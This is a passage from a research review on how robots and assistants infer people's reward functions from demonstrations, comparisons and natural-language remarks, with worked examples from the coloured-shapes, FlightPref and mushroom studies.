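Jeon and colleagues also tested wrong values of β₀. When the simulated person chose the type of feedback at random but the robot assumed the choice was not random, the robot's belief and behaviour got considerably worse. When the person chose with moderate reliability, the robot's exact estimate of β₀ had very little effect on its belief. They conclude that a robot should drop the assumption for people who seem to choose the type of feedback poorly.

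Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest instead that the choice of feedback type can show which types users find suitable, and they warn about confounding factors. On that reading, an owner who speaks may only be showing that she prefers speaking.

### What later comparisons cover

The taxonomy by Metz and colleagues draws on 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions, several of which separate remarks from demonstrations and pushes. Demonstrations and pushes concern particular behaviour, but a remark can concern a feature in general. A remark can also cover situations that haven't happened, whereas a correction responds to something the robot did. In Metz and colleagues' example, the owner of a household robot with a mop can complain that the robot made the carpet wet, or tell it to walk round the carpet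 whenever it is carrying the mop.

They class natural language as implicit feedback, which a system must translate before a reward model can use it. They mention one simple translator, a sentiment classifier that turns a remark into −1, 0 or +1. For "avoid the rug", the classifier would discard nearly everything that the choice model extracts, including which object the owner mentioned.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback across ten simulated tasks, including walking and driving. The researchers generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. For each type, they trained neural networks to predict reward, then used the predictions to train simulated robots and cars. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, although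 demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Descriptions also worked well when the researchers added errors to the feedback.

The descriptions contained no words, so the result is weaker evidence for language than it seems. A program grouped similar combinations of situation and action into as many as 10,000 clusters and labelled each cluster with its average true reward. No owner could supply 10,000 accurate scores, and a sentence such as "avoid the rug" contains no score. The result supports feedback about general kinds of situation, if somebody can obtain it.

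The demonstrations in the study were also weaker than those in Jeon and colleagues' formula. The networks learned to score each demonstration above random behaviour, rather than above every other trajectory the person could have shown. Beating random behaviour is easy, so this comparison leaves out much of what makes a demonstration informative. The demonstrations also came from trained programs that might have been imperfect, while the descriptions came directly from the true reward.

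Averaging the predictions from all six types did not reliably help. On one running task the average matched the best single type, but on a walking task it did no better than a typical single type and sometimes did worse.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, asked what a robot could learn from unlimited feedback of one type from a teacher who never makes mistakes. They proved that comparisons leave fewer possible reward functions than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. For each proof, they assumed that at least one comparison rules out a reward function that the other type of feedback leaves possible.

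The rug example satisfies this assumption for demonstrations. If the owner who minds the rug demonstrates going round it without error, the robot can infer that she prefers this to crossing the rug and to staying put. However often she repeats the demonstration, it doesn't reveal which of those other two she prefers. The robot needs that ranking if a closed door blocks the way round, because they are then its only options. A single comparison between the two would provide it.

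With little feedback, the order is different. On a tiny map with two features, Larian and colleagues measured how many reward functions remained after 1 to 20 pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the fewest throughout that range. Comparisons caught up only at about 15 pieces and had not overtaken demonstrations by 20. With corrections and emergency stops, the number levelled off early because new ones mostly repeated what earlier ones had established. This agrees with the 2020 experiment and suggests that an owner who will give only a few pieces of feedback should start with a demonstration.

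The study didn't include language feedback, so its ranking leaves out remarks, but one result is relevant to them. On maps with lava, when the researchers chose the feedback at random, the robot learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons. The stops clustered just before the robot entered lava, while two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Spontaneous remarks might have the same advantage, since people tend to comment on what bothers them.

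Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function uncertain. If a room has no rug, every trajectory in it covers zero metres of rug, so no demonstration, correction or comparison there can reveal the weight on that feature. They propose teaching robots in several environments, using an algorithm to select environments for the differences they expose. In simulations, robots taught this way lost no reward on new grid maps.

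An owner in the room without a rug could say, "Avoid rugs." Under Jeon and colleagues' grounding, the robot would learn nothing from this remark, because every trajectory in the room obeys it. To learn from it, the robot would have to connect the words to the feature itself, or to trajectories in rooms it hasn't entered.

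## Praise, commands and descriptions in a game of coloured shapes

A learner can connect a remark such as "Avoid rugs" to a feature by treating the speaker's disapproval as evidence about that feature's weight. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built learners that work this way in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021. They watched how people teach each other by chat, without telling them what kind of remark to make, then built models to learn from the same sort of messages.

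### Ten levels of teaching by chat

The researchers recruited 208 people online and put them in pairs. One player, the learner, steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes while the other, the teacher, watched. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher could see the values. Both players earned the same bonus, which depended on the learner's score, so the teacher had good reason to help.

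An object's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined how good or bad. For one teacher, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. For other teachers, the same values applied to different colours and shapes. With six ways to assign the three colours and six ways to assign the three shapes, there were 36 possible reward functions.

Each pair played a practice level and then ten scored levels. A level had 20 objects, five in each corner, and the learner had eight seconds, enough to reach only one corner. Each level therefore had 124 possible hauls, because each of the four corners offered 31 ways to take at least one of its five objects. Each haul counts as a trajectory here, since only the objects affect the score. After each level, the teacher could type for as long as they liked.

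Each of the 104 pairs produced one message per level, 1,040 in total, though some may have been empty. Sumers and colleagues sorted this feedback into three forms from research on human teaching. For each form, they specified the target features, which are the features the remark is about.

| Form | Example from the game | Target features | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Those of the objects the learner just collected | 63% |
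| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Those the words mention | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | Those of the objects in the place the words mention | 6% |

An episode is one level with its feedback. The shares add up to more than 100% because a teacher could use several forms in one episode. They are estimates because the remarks were sorted by a classifier, trained on 685 hand-labelled remarks, that made some mistakes.

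MacGlashan and colleagues and Fu and colleagues had both studied commands, but people rarely gave them in this game. Sumers and colleagues suggest that this is because, in the game, specifying the best set of objects to collect takes more effort than saying which objects are good. People directing a robot around a house might well give more commands.

Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner's score rose. The trend reversed on level 6, where learners did badly. This suggests teachers were responding to the learner's performance and not just running out of things to explain. If so, the form of a remark is also evidence, because a teacher who is still describing shapes is probably not yet satisfied. Jeon and colleagues' two-stage model of feedback could use that evidence, but the models in this study don't.

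### Sentiment as a noisy reading of the weights

The simplest model reduces each remark to two things: a list of target features, f, and a sentiment, ζ, which is a number for how positive or negative the words are. It then assumes that

ζ = f · θ + noise

where θ is again the list of weights. If a teacher sounds pleased about something, the features of that thing probably have positive weights. The model uses Bayesian linear regression, which keeps a belief about the weights and revises it after every remark to fit the sentiments heard so far.

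Sumers and colleagues split each message at its punctuation marks and treated each piece as a separate remark. They measured sentiment with VADER, a program designed for social media posts that returns a number between −1 and 1, and multiplied the result by 30. They identified target features with search patterns that matched words such as "pink", "magenta", "purple" and "violet" to one colour, and used other patterns for the four corners. They scaled f so that its entries add up to 1, which gives a remark about one shape the same influence as praise for collecting five objects.

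The initial belief about each weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 25. Its standard deviation is 5, so about 95% of the probability lies between −10 and 10, the range of values in the practice level. The noise has a variance of 0.5. The researchers chose that figure and the multiplier of 30 by trying different values and keeping those that worked best.

### Two remarks worked through

"The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of +13 and one target feature. The new estimate of that feature's weight is an average of the old estimate and the sentiment, weighted by the variances:

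(0.5 × 0 + 25 × 13) / (0.5 + 25) = 12.7

After one sentence, the variance falls from 25 to 0.49 (a standard deviation of 5 to 0.7), so the robot is almost certain about light-blue squares. The estimate is higher than any object's true value, but this doesn't change which haul looks best if the other weights are inflated to the same degree, because only their proportions matter.

Now suppose the learner has collected one pink square and one pink triangle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", with a sentiment of +17. Each feature enters f as 0.5, so the model treats 17 as a reading of the average of the two weights. Before the remark, this average has a variance of 12.5. The new estimate is therefore

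17 × 12.5 / (12.5 + 0.5) = 16.3

The praise reduces the standard deviation of the average of the two weights from 3.5 to 0.7. The robot becomes no more certain about the difference between them, whose standard deviation stays at 7.1. It estimates both weights at 16.3, although for the teacher described above a pink square is worth about 9 points and a pink triangle about 2.

The unresolved split affects what the robot does next. Before each level, it draws one set of weights at random from its belief and takes the haul that scores best under them. Given a choice between a pink square and a pink triangle, it is equally likely to take either.

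A description can make the regression's estimates worse. Suppose the teacher adds that pink squares are high valued, again with a sentiment of +13. The estimates become 13.1 for squares and 19.3 for triangles, so the robot concludes that triangles are better even though the teacher singled out squares. If the two weights average about 17 and one is about 13, the other has to be higher. The same problem arises if the teacher describes first and praises later. It comes from comparing the strength of wording across remarks, when people may use warmer words for a good performance than for a shape.

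The robot could avoid this by asking directly whether the teacher preferred a haul of one pink square or a haul of one pink triangle. The answer would concern only the difference that the praise left open. If the robot starts with the belief it holds after the praise, and the teacher answers by Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the expected information gain is about 0.74 bits, out of at most 1 bit for a two-way question.

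In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a general method for such questions, starting from demonstrations. Their robot first works out which features the person demonstrated consistently, which they neglected, and which are irrelevant. It keeps its estimates for the first group, discards those for the neglected features, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It then asks mainly about the neglected features and tells the person which features to attend to when answering. In simulations with few questions, the revised starting belief did up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In a user study, both the revised belief and the explanations improved the learned reward. The approach might also work for praise, which leaves some weights uncertain too, but Merker and colleagues did not test it on remarks.

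### Two rules for what the teacher leaves out

Sumers and colleagues call the model so far "literal". Their "pragmatic" model adds two rules based on Grice's account of cooperative conversation.

Teachers often wrote just "top left" or "pink circles", which VADER scores as neutral. They usually meant that these were good, so the first rule gives any neutral remark a sentiment of +15. The second rule assumes that teachers mention what matters. After each update, the model makes another with a sentiment of −30 for every feature the remark was not about, so features that nobody mentions or praises gradually lose value. This also counteracts the mistake about triangles by lowering their weight when the teacher mentions only squares.

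Both rules are shortcuts. Unlike the formal pragmatic listener, this model always lowers its estimate of a feature that the speaker doesn't mention. That suits a game in which the learner needs to find a few valuable objects among many, but it could cause serious errors in a house. If an owner said "I like it when you charge in the living room", the robot would lower its estimate of every other room, including those she has no opinion about.

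### A network trained on the conversations

Hand-written search patterns work only for the game they were written for, so the researchers also trained a small neural network to infer rewards without them. It received the words of a message and a count of the objects the learner had just collected, and predicted a reward for each of the nine combinations of colour and shape.

Most games had positive scores, and a network trained on all of them might have learned that everything is good. The researchers therefore left out enough positive-scoring games to equal the number of negative ones, which left 388 episodes from 98 teachers. They made a version of each episode for each of the 36 reward functions by swapping the colours and shapes in both the objects and the words. They tested the network only on teachers and reward functions absent from its training data.

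The network learned to treat at least two of the three forms of feedback differently, though nobody had told it about them. It changed the reward for a colour or shape when a message named one, regardless of what the learner had collected, and applied messages containing only praise or criticism to the objects the learner had just collected. This is good evidence that the distinction exists in how people teach and isn't just convenient for the modeller.

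The network failed on descriptions with negative sentiment, such as "I think Yellow is bad", a real message from the game. These descriptions were rare in its training data. To understand similar remarks, such as "Avoid the rug", a household robot trained in the same way would need many more examples of people saying what they dislike.

### The test with live teachers

The researchers recruited 148 new participants and paired each with one of the three models. They also replayed the messages from the original human pairs to the models. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels.

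| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher | Live games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal model | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 |
| Pragmatic model | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Trained network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | 104 |

Sumers and colleagues pooled live and replayed games and estimated that the pragmatic model beat the literal one by 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and the network by 11.5 points (3.7 to 19.4). The literal model and the network did not clearly differ, and they performed almost equally with live teachers. A preliminary version of the paper claimed that both sentiment models significantly outperformed the network, but the pairwise comparisons support this only for the pragmatic one.

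The benefit of a live teacher grew over the ten levels. A live teacher can respond to the model's own mistakes, while a replayed message was a response to a human learner's actions in another game.

The pragmatic model came within 1.5 points of human learners, but the comparison is uneven. Human learners saw their score after every level, which told them something about what the objects were worth. The models did not see scores, and people would probably have done worse without the scores. But people had eight seconds to steer the robot by hand, while the models selected the best haul under their current weights. Some human learners also ignored their teachers, and the researchers kept those pairs in the data. The result shows that two simple rules recover much of what teachers imply in this game, but it is weaker evidence that the model understands teachers nearly as well as people do.

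To see which remarks the models learned the most from, the researchers drew messages at random from the whole collection, along with the hauls they referred to. They trained each model on them and tested it on 100 new levels.

| Messages used | Literal model | Pragmatic model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40.5 | 52.5 |
| Evaluative only | 38.7 | 50.4 |
| Descriptive only | 40.6 | 58.2 |
| Imperative only | 16.7 | 31.7 |

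The pragmatic model learned most from descriptions, and the two rules helped more with descriptions than with any other form. The network scored 53.2 on descriptions. These descriptions are in people's own words, so they are better evidence for language than the wordless "descriptions" that did well in Metz and colleagues' 2025 comparison. But the literal model did barely better with descriptions than with praise. Much of the advantage of descriptions came from what teachers implied by mentioning some features and not others.

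Commands did worst, probably because of how the model interprets them. "Top left would have been better" refers to a corner with five objects, some of which may be bad. The model spreads the approval over all five, so a command leaves the same kind of uncertainty that praise left between squares and triangles, but more of it. Commands that named the exact objects to collect would have given the model much more information.

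### What a sentiment score leaves out

The regression calculates how probable a sentiment is, given the weights and the target features, but not how likely the teacher was to choose this remark over another. It has no list of alternatives like the one in Jeon and colleagues' formula, so the literal model learns nothing from a teacher's choice to mention squares rather than triangles. The pragmatic model's second rule recovers some of this information by treating every unmentioned feature alike.

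Leaving out the alternatives means the designer doesn't have to list the possible remarks, so a missing one can't mislead the robot as it did in the rug example. The designer instead has to decide what each remark is about. When a teacher says "Good job", the models assume she is judging what the learner collected, but Sumers and colleagues note that she could be judging what the learner seemed to want. Suppose a learner heads for the right corner and runs out of time after picking up one worthless object. If the teacher praised the attempt, the models would raise the weight of the worthless object.

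A single number is also a poor measure of mixed feelings. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* illustrates its method with the remark "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!" The method splits the remark at the comma, which separates the approval from the advice. Without the comma, one sentiment score would have to cover both. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues more broadly against turning comments into numbers, since comments that mix praise and criticism are far more common than purely positive or negative ones.

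*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) returns to modelling how speakers choose their words. It assumes they want both to prompt a good action and to describe their preferences accurately.

### What replaced the word lists

The search patterns worked because the game had only three colours, three shapes and four corners. In a house, nobody could list every way of referring to a rug, let alone everything else an owner might mention.

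One replacement is to turn whole remarks into lists of numbers, called vectors, that a reward model can use directly. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) trained a system that places trajectories and comparative remarks in a shared space, so it can relate words to motion without a dictionary. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses an existing language encoder, T5, without training it further. People choose the better of two trajectories and can add a reason, such as "because it avoids collisions", which the encoder converts into a vector. Such encoders learn from large amounts of text and tend to give similar phrases similar vectors, so the designer doesn't have to collect synonyms. However, checking how the system interpreted a remark is harder than with a search pattern.

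Other systems use a language model to extract something people can read. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), users with paralysis watch an assistive robot do a task and then comment in their own words. A language model uses the comments and information about the user's abilities and equipment to select settings such as low, medium or high speed. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the regression. A language model proposes how much each weight should change, and the robot treats the proposal as a noisy reading of the change the speaker wants.

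Sumers and colleagues also fixed the features in advance, so no feature matched a remark about anything other than colours, shapes and corners. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets remarks change the list of features. When someone tells a robot carrying coffee, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance to the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover other electronics, and removes a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. The model also writes the code that measures each new feature. In the paper's tests, combining adding, broadening and removing features earned more reward than a method that could only add them.

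In the game of coloured shapes, Sumers and colleagues supplied the features and learned the weights from words. The 2026 system instead learns the features from words and the weights from demonstrations. It learns from the remark about the laptop that distance to electronics matters, but it needs the demonstrations to learn whether the robot should move closer or keep away.

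## Requests and preferences: booking flights and choosing mushrooms

A traveller looks at a list of flights and says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." This is a request for one flight on the list, and a booking assistant could simply book it. But the traveller could have identified the same flight by its price or arrival time, so her mention of the airline is a hint about what to book next month, when the list will be different.

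The example comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, in which Jessy Lin, Daniel Fried and colleagues model speakers whose requests also reveal their preferences. Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive. An assistant that considered only which flight the traveller wanted might conclude that she likes expensive flights. But because she named the airline, it is a more likely reason for her choice, and she may still prefer to pay less.

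### A speaker with two aims

Lin and colleagues write the probability of a remark as a mixture:

P(remark | θ, options) = α · P_action(remark | θ, options) + (1 − α) · P_reward(remark | θ)

P_action describes a speaker who wants the right flight now. She first picks a flight by Boltzmann choice, then makes a remark that would lead a literal listener to that flight. Lin and colleagues set β to infinity in the first step, so she always picks the flight she likes best. P_reward describes a speaker who tells the assistant what she likes, regardless of which flights are available.

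The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how "nearsighted" the speaker is. This α is unrelated to the one in Goodman and Stuhlmüller's formula. At α = 1, a listener can learn preferences only from the flight a remark points to, much as in Jeon and colleagues' formula. P_reward lets a listener learn from "Avoid rugs" even in a room without a rug, because an owner who dislikes rugs is more likely to say it wherever she is.

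### Two flights worked through

Suppose flight 1 is with JetBlue and arrives four hours before the traveller's meeting, while flight 2 is with Delta and arrives just in time. The assistant thinks the traveller is equally likely to care only about flying JetBlue, only about arriving early or only about arriving just in time. The traveller can say "the JetBlue flight", "the early flight" or "the late flight".

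For P_action, the first two travellers both want flight 1. Two of the remarks pick it out equally well, so each traveller says "the JetBlue flight" half the time. The third traveller wants flight 2 and never says it. For P_reward, assume that each traveller names her own preference 80% of the time and makes each of the other remarks 10% of the time. With α = 0.5, the probability that the traveller who likes JetBlue says "the JetBlue flight" is

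0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65

After hearing "the JetBlue flight", the assistant's posterior is:

| Speaker model | Likes JetBlue | Likes arriving early | Likes arriving just in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only (α = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reward only (α = 0) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Only the mixed model favours one flight over the other in both of the next two months. Next month, the choice is between a late JetBlue flight and an early United flight. The action-only model rates them equally, because it gives the first two travellers equal probability. The other two models favour JetBlue. The month after, both flights are with United, one early and one late. The reward-only model rates these equally, because the traveller didn't mention arrival times. The other two models favour the early flight, since the flight she asked for was early.

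The mixture also gives a more cautious estimate, because it treats the remark as coming from one aim or the other, without knowing which. Multiplying the two likelihoods would raise the assistant's probability that she likes JetBlue to 0.89, but it would count one remark as two independent pieces of evidence.

### The FlightPref game

To test the model on real remarks, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers as customer and assistant in a flight-booking game called FlightPref. The customer saw a reward function with eight weights, each −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, for features including the airline, price, number of stops and arrival time. The assistant saw only the flights.

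Each game had six rounds with three flights per round. In the first round, the customer described the flight she wanted. From then on, the assistant could guess the best flight or ask for another remark. A correct guess earned 25 points, asking for a remark lost 20 and a wrong guess lost 100. Customers therefore had a reason to say something that would still be useful in later rounds.

The researchers collected 2,568 remarks from 813 games. Some remarks only identified a flight, such as "i like the flight that is $64", which is useless once no flight has that price. Some customers tried to list everything they cared about. Many remarks fell between the two, such as "One stop that is short", which picks out a flight and suggests a general preference but doesn't show how the customer would trade stops against price.

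The models played the assistant's part in 91 of the games. After each remark, they updated their belief about the weights, and the researchers tested the resulting estimate on 1,000 random sets of three flights. The score is how often the best flight under the estimate was also the best under the true weights.

| Model | Accuracy on unseen choices |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| Action only | 52.8% |
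| Reward only | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Knows three of the eight weights exactly | 60.2% |
| Switches to the better single-aim model each round | 62.9% |

The combined model was 6.3 points better than the action-only model and 1.3 points better than the reward-only model, and both differences were statistically significant. Most of the improvement over earlier methods therefore came from treating words as direct evidence about preferences, and the inferred flight added a little more.

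Considering what else the speaker might have said also helped. Two variants predicted the weights directly from the words, without calculating how likely the speaker was to choose those words over others. They scored 53.6% and 52.7%, 4 to 5 points below the reward-only model. To make the calculation manageable, Lin and colleagues used a fixed list of short remarks from the training data as the alternatives. The list is crude, but using it still improved results on real language.

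The switching model in the last row is an oracle. In each round, it picks whichever single-aim model turns out to be more accurate, which a real assistant couldn't know. Its score of 62.9% suggests that an assistant could do better by working out which aim is behind a particular remark. The score probably overstates the possible gain, because picking the better of two imperfect models after the fact would raise the score even if every remark had the same mix of aims.

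The reward-only model did best on long descriptions, such as one from a customer who would never fly with two of the airlines if she had a choice, while the action-only model did best on brief remarks such as "the cheaper the better". Remarks like "i like the cheap jetblue flight" fall in between, because the customer might like JetBlue or might only be using the name to tell two cheap flights apart.

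The 91 games were the highest-scoring ones, so the remarks came from pairs who had communicated well, which favoured the models. The preferences were also artificial. A customer who could read her eight weights off a screen could describe them more exactly than most people can describe their own tastes.

### Words help early, choices help later

The combined model's lead over the action-only model was largest after the first few remarks and generally shrank as the game went on. Its lead over the reward-only model generally grew, and was statistically significant only after five or six remarks.

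Lin and colleagues attribute this to customers' tendency to mention their most extreme preferences, so that a single remark could reveal the weights that mattered most. Later remarks often repeated those preferences. If a customer has already said twice that she wants JetBlue, the assistant learns very little from hearing it a third time.

Her choice of flight still tells it something. If she wants flight 1 out of three, then

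θ · Φ(flight 1) ≥ θ · Φ(flight 2) and θ · Φ(flight 1) ≥ θ · Φ(flight 3)

Each inequality involves every feature on which the two flights differ, including those the customer never mentions. The action-only model starts slowly because one choice leaves many sets of weights possible, but a new list of flights produces new inequalities that can rule some of them out. In one game, a customer talked about price and stops but not arrival time, and the action-only model inferred from the flight she meant that she liked its arrival time.

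The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for the later rounds. Lin and colleagues had fewer than 25 examples with five remarks and fewer than 25 with six, so they combined the two groups. Those games also differ from the rest, because a customer spoke that often only if her assistant kept asking for help or guessing wrong.

The models also had to infer the chosen flight from the words, and the network they used for this was right only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the updates where the network was wrong, the combined model's lead over the reward-only model after six remarks rose to 6 points. A real booking site could avoid most of these mistakes by letting the customer click on the flight as well.

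### Mushrooms and the horizon

Lin and colleagues used α = 0.5 for every remark. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, also from 2022, Sumers and colleagues instead made the balance between the two aims depend on how long the listener will have to act alone.

The mushroom task was a contextual bandit, in which an agent repeatedly sees some options, picks one and receives its reward. The pick doesn't affect which options come next, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. Each mushroom's reward was the sum of its colour value (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture value (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1), so a spotted green mushroom was worth 3 points. Three colours and three textures gave nine kinds of mushroom. Each patch contained three different kinds, so there were 84 possible patches.

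A guide who knows the values sees the first patch and makes one remark to a tourist. The horizon, H, is the number of patches in which the tourist then picks a mushroom. At H = 1, the tourist picks only from the patch the guide can see. At H = 4, the tourist also picks from three patches that neither of them has seen. Sumers and colleagues describe a short horizon as low autonomy, because the listener gets frequent guidance, and a long one as high autonomy.

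The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is −2". A literal listener follows the instruction if that kind is in the patch, and otherwise picks at random. After a description, it takes the stated value as true and usually picks the mushroom with the highest expected reward. The value of a remark to the guide is

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

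U_present is the reward the listener can expect in the visible patch, and U_future is the expected reward in an average patch. The fraction 1/H has much the same role as α, but α mixes two kinds of speaker, while this formula describes one speaker who weighs both aims when choosing her words.

Suppose the visible patch contains a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). The study's formulas give these values per mushroom picked:

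| Remark | Visible patch (H = 1) | Average patch | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

For a single pick, the instruction is best because it guarantees the best mushroom in view. But two thirds of patches have no spotted red mushroom, and in those the listener has to guess. For two picks, the warning about blue is the best of these remarks because it helps a little with the current pick and much more with the next. For four picks, the remark about green is best, even though no green mushroom is in view.

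Sumers and colleagues found the same shift in simulations across all 84 patches. At long horizons, speakers who could use either instructions or descriptions used only descriptions. Larger patches made instructions more attractive, because an instruction can always single out the best mushroom, while one feature is less likely to do so when there are many mushrooms.

### Inferring the horizon from the remark

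A listener who knows H can infer the speaker's reward function from the remark, as the pragmatic listener does in the Rational Speech Acts model. Usually the listener doesn't know H. If it assumes H = 1, it concludes only that the speaker prefers one visible mushroom to the others. If it wrongly assumes a long horizon, it mistakes a passing request for a general rule.

Sumers and colleagues therefore have the listener infer both at once:

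P(θ | remark, patch) ∝ Σ P(remark | θ, patch, H) × P(H) × P(θ), summed over every H

The form of the remark is evidence about the horizon H. In the patch above, suppose the guide has only the four remarks in the table and follows Boltzmann choice with a rationality parameter of 3. She gives the instruction 55% of the time at H = 1 and 10% at H = 4. If the two horizons were equally likely beforehand, hearing the instruction raises the probability of H = 1 to 84%, and hearing "green is +2" raises the probability of H = 4 to 97%. This calculation uses the true mushroom values. The actual listener doesn't know them, so it repeats the calculation for every possible reward function and weighs the results.

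### What human guides chose to say

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept the data of the 99 who passed their checks. Each advised 28 tourists who would pick from one, two or four patches, which gave 2,772 remarks. Participants chose the remarks from drop-down menus with nine instructions and 16 descriptions, so the study tests which kind of remark people choose, but not whether a machine can understand free speech.

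As the model predicted, participants favoured instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at the longer horizons. The researchers then gave the remarks to several listeners and calculated the reward each could expect in an average patch. They also let each listener combine the remark with its own experience over 25 picks, and measured its regret, the reward it lost compared with always picking the best mushroom.

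| Listener | Expected reward per pick | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No remark, only its own experience | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned only 0.01 more per pick than the one that knew it, and it had higher regret. Inferring the horizon can earn more because people didn't follow the theory exactly. For example, a guide might give a general description to a tourist with only one patch to visit, and a listener that relied on the known horizon would then read the remark too narrowly.

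The literal listener's regret shows a drawback of simply obeying instructions. Fifty-seven percent of the instructions named a kind of mushroom that was not the best overall. A literal listener kept taking that kind whenever it appeared, even after its own experience suggested that another mushroom in the patch was better.

### Why pragmatic inference hurt on descriptions

Overall, the pragmatic listener that inferred H earned 0.15 more per pick than the literal one. All of this gain came from the 1,203 instructions, on which it earned 0.423 more on average. It earned 0.067 less on the 1,569 descriptions. Both differences were statistically significant.

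The gain is large because a literal listener misses most of the information in an instruction. From "Take the spotted red one," it learns nothing about patches without spotted red mushrooms. A pragmatic listener infers that spots are probably good, and can use that in any patch.

A description is enough for the literal listener, which takes "spotted is +1" to mean exactly that. The pragmatic listener assumes a reward-oriented guide, who may exaggerate as the speakers in the 2021 simulations did. In the example above with H = 2, the false remark "spotted is +2" is worth 0.81, more than any remark in the table. So when the guide says "spotted is +1", the pragmatic listener gives considerable probability to other values, including +2.

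But the participants almost always told the truth, so the listener corrected for exaggeration that wasn't there and lost accurate information. A household robot that doubted every plain statement of its owner's preferences would be hard to justify. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the speaker model, which would restore part of the belief-oriented speaker of the Rational Speech Acts model.

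In the game of coloured shapes, where teachers often left their approval unsaid, the pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions. In the mushroom task, the menus required every guide to state a value, so there was little left to infer, and applying the rules could make the results worse.

Language models can also hold on to a pragmatic reading for too long. In a building task with incomplete instructions, *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) measured how often models kept their pragmatic choice after feedback suggested it was a mistake. Claude kept it in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. According to the study, some people also keep the pragmatic reading, but with less confidence, while others start to guess.

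### Later work on flights and mushrooms

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use both tasks to study what a speaker leaves out. They ask a person which of two options is better, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. They assume that any feature she doesn't mention was irrelevant. If she prefers mushroom A to mushroom B because of its colour, they swap the two mushrooms' smells and add the new pair to the training data with the same answer.

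Peng and colleagues point out that if she doesn't mention smell, it might not matter to her at all, or it might not have mattered between these two mushrooms. They chose the second, narrower reading, so their method swaps only the values in the pair she saw and adds no new ones. The horizon raises the same question of scope for requests.

FlightPref shows why the broader reading would be risky. The researchers drew the weights at random from five values, one of which was zero, so about six of the eight features mattered to a typical customer. A customer who mentioned two of them left out about four others she cared about. The narrower reading can still work, because a swapped pair keeps the right answer as long as the unmentioned features are too weak to reverse it.

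With real FlightPref remarks and 20 reward functions, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a standard method that used only the person's choices. This gain can't be attributed to the remarks alone, because the method also received the feature-by-feature answers. In simulations with mushrooms, the remarks helped even without those answers, and the full method's advantage was greatest when few features mattered. In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, those who also described their reasons did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only compared mushrooms.

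Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also used flight booking, but without remarks from the customer. They had language models recommend flights to simulated customers, then told the models which flight the customer had chosen. This corresponds to the action half of Lin and colleagues' speaker, except that the model sees the chosen flight instead of having to infer it.

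An ideal Bayesian assistant improved from 58% accuracy after one round to 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small language model released in 2024, stayed at 37%, and most of the other models in the study, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, improved little after the first round. These flights had only four features, so the scores aren't comparable with those for FlightPref. But an assistant that stops learning from choices after one round will miss what later choices show about unmentioned preferences.

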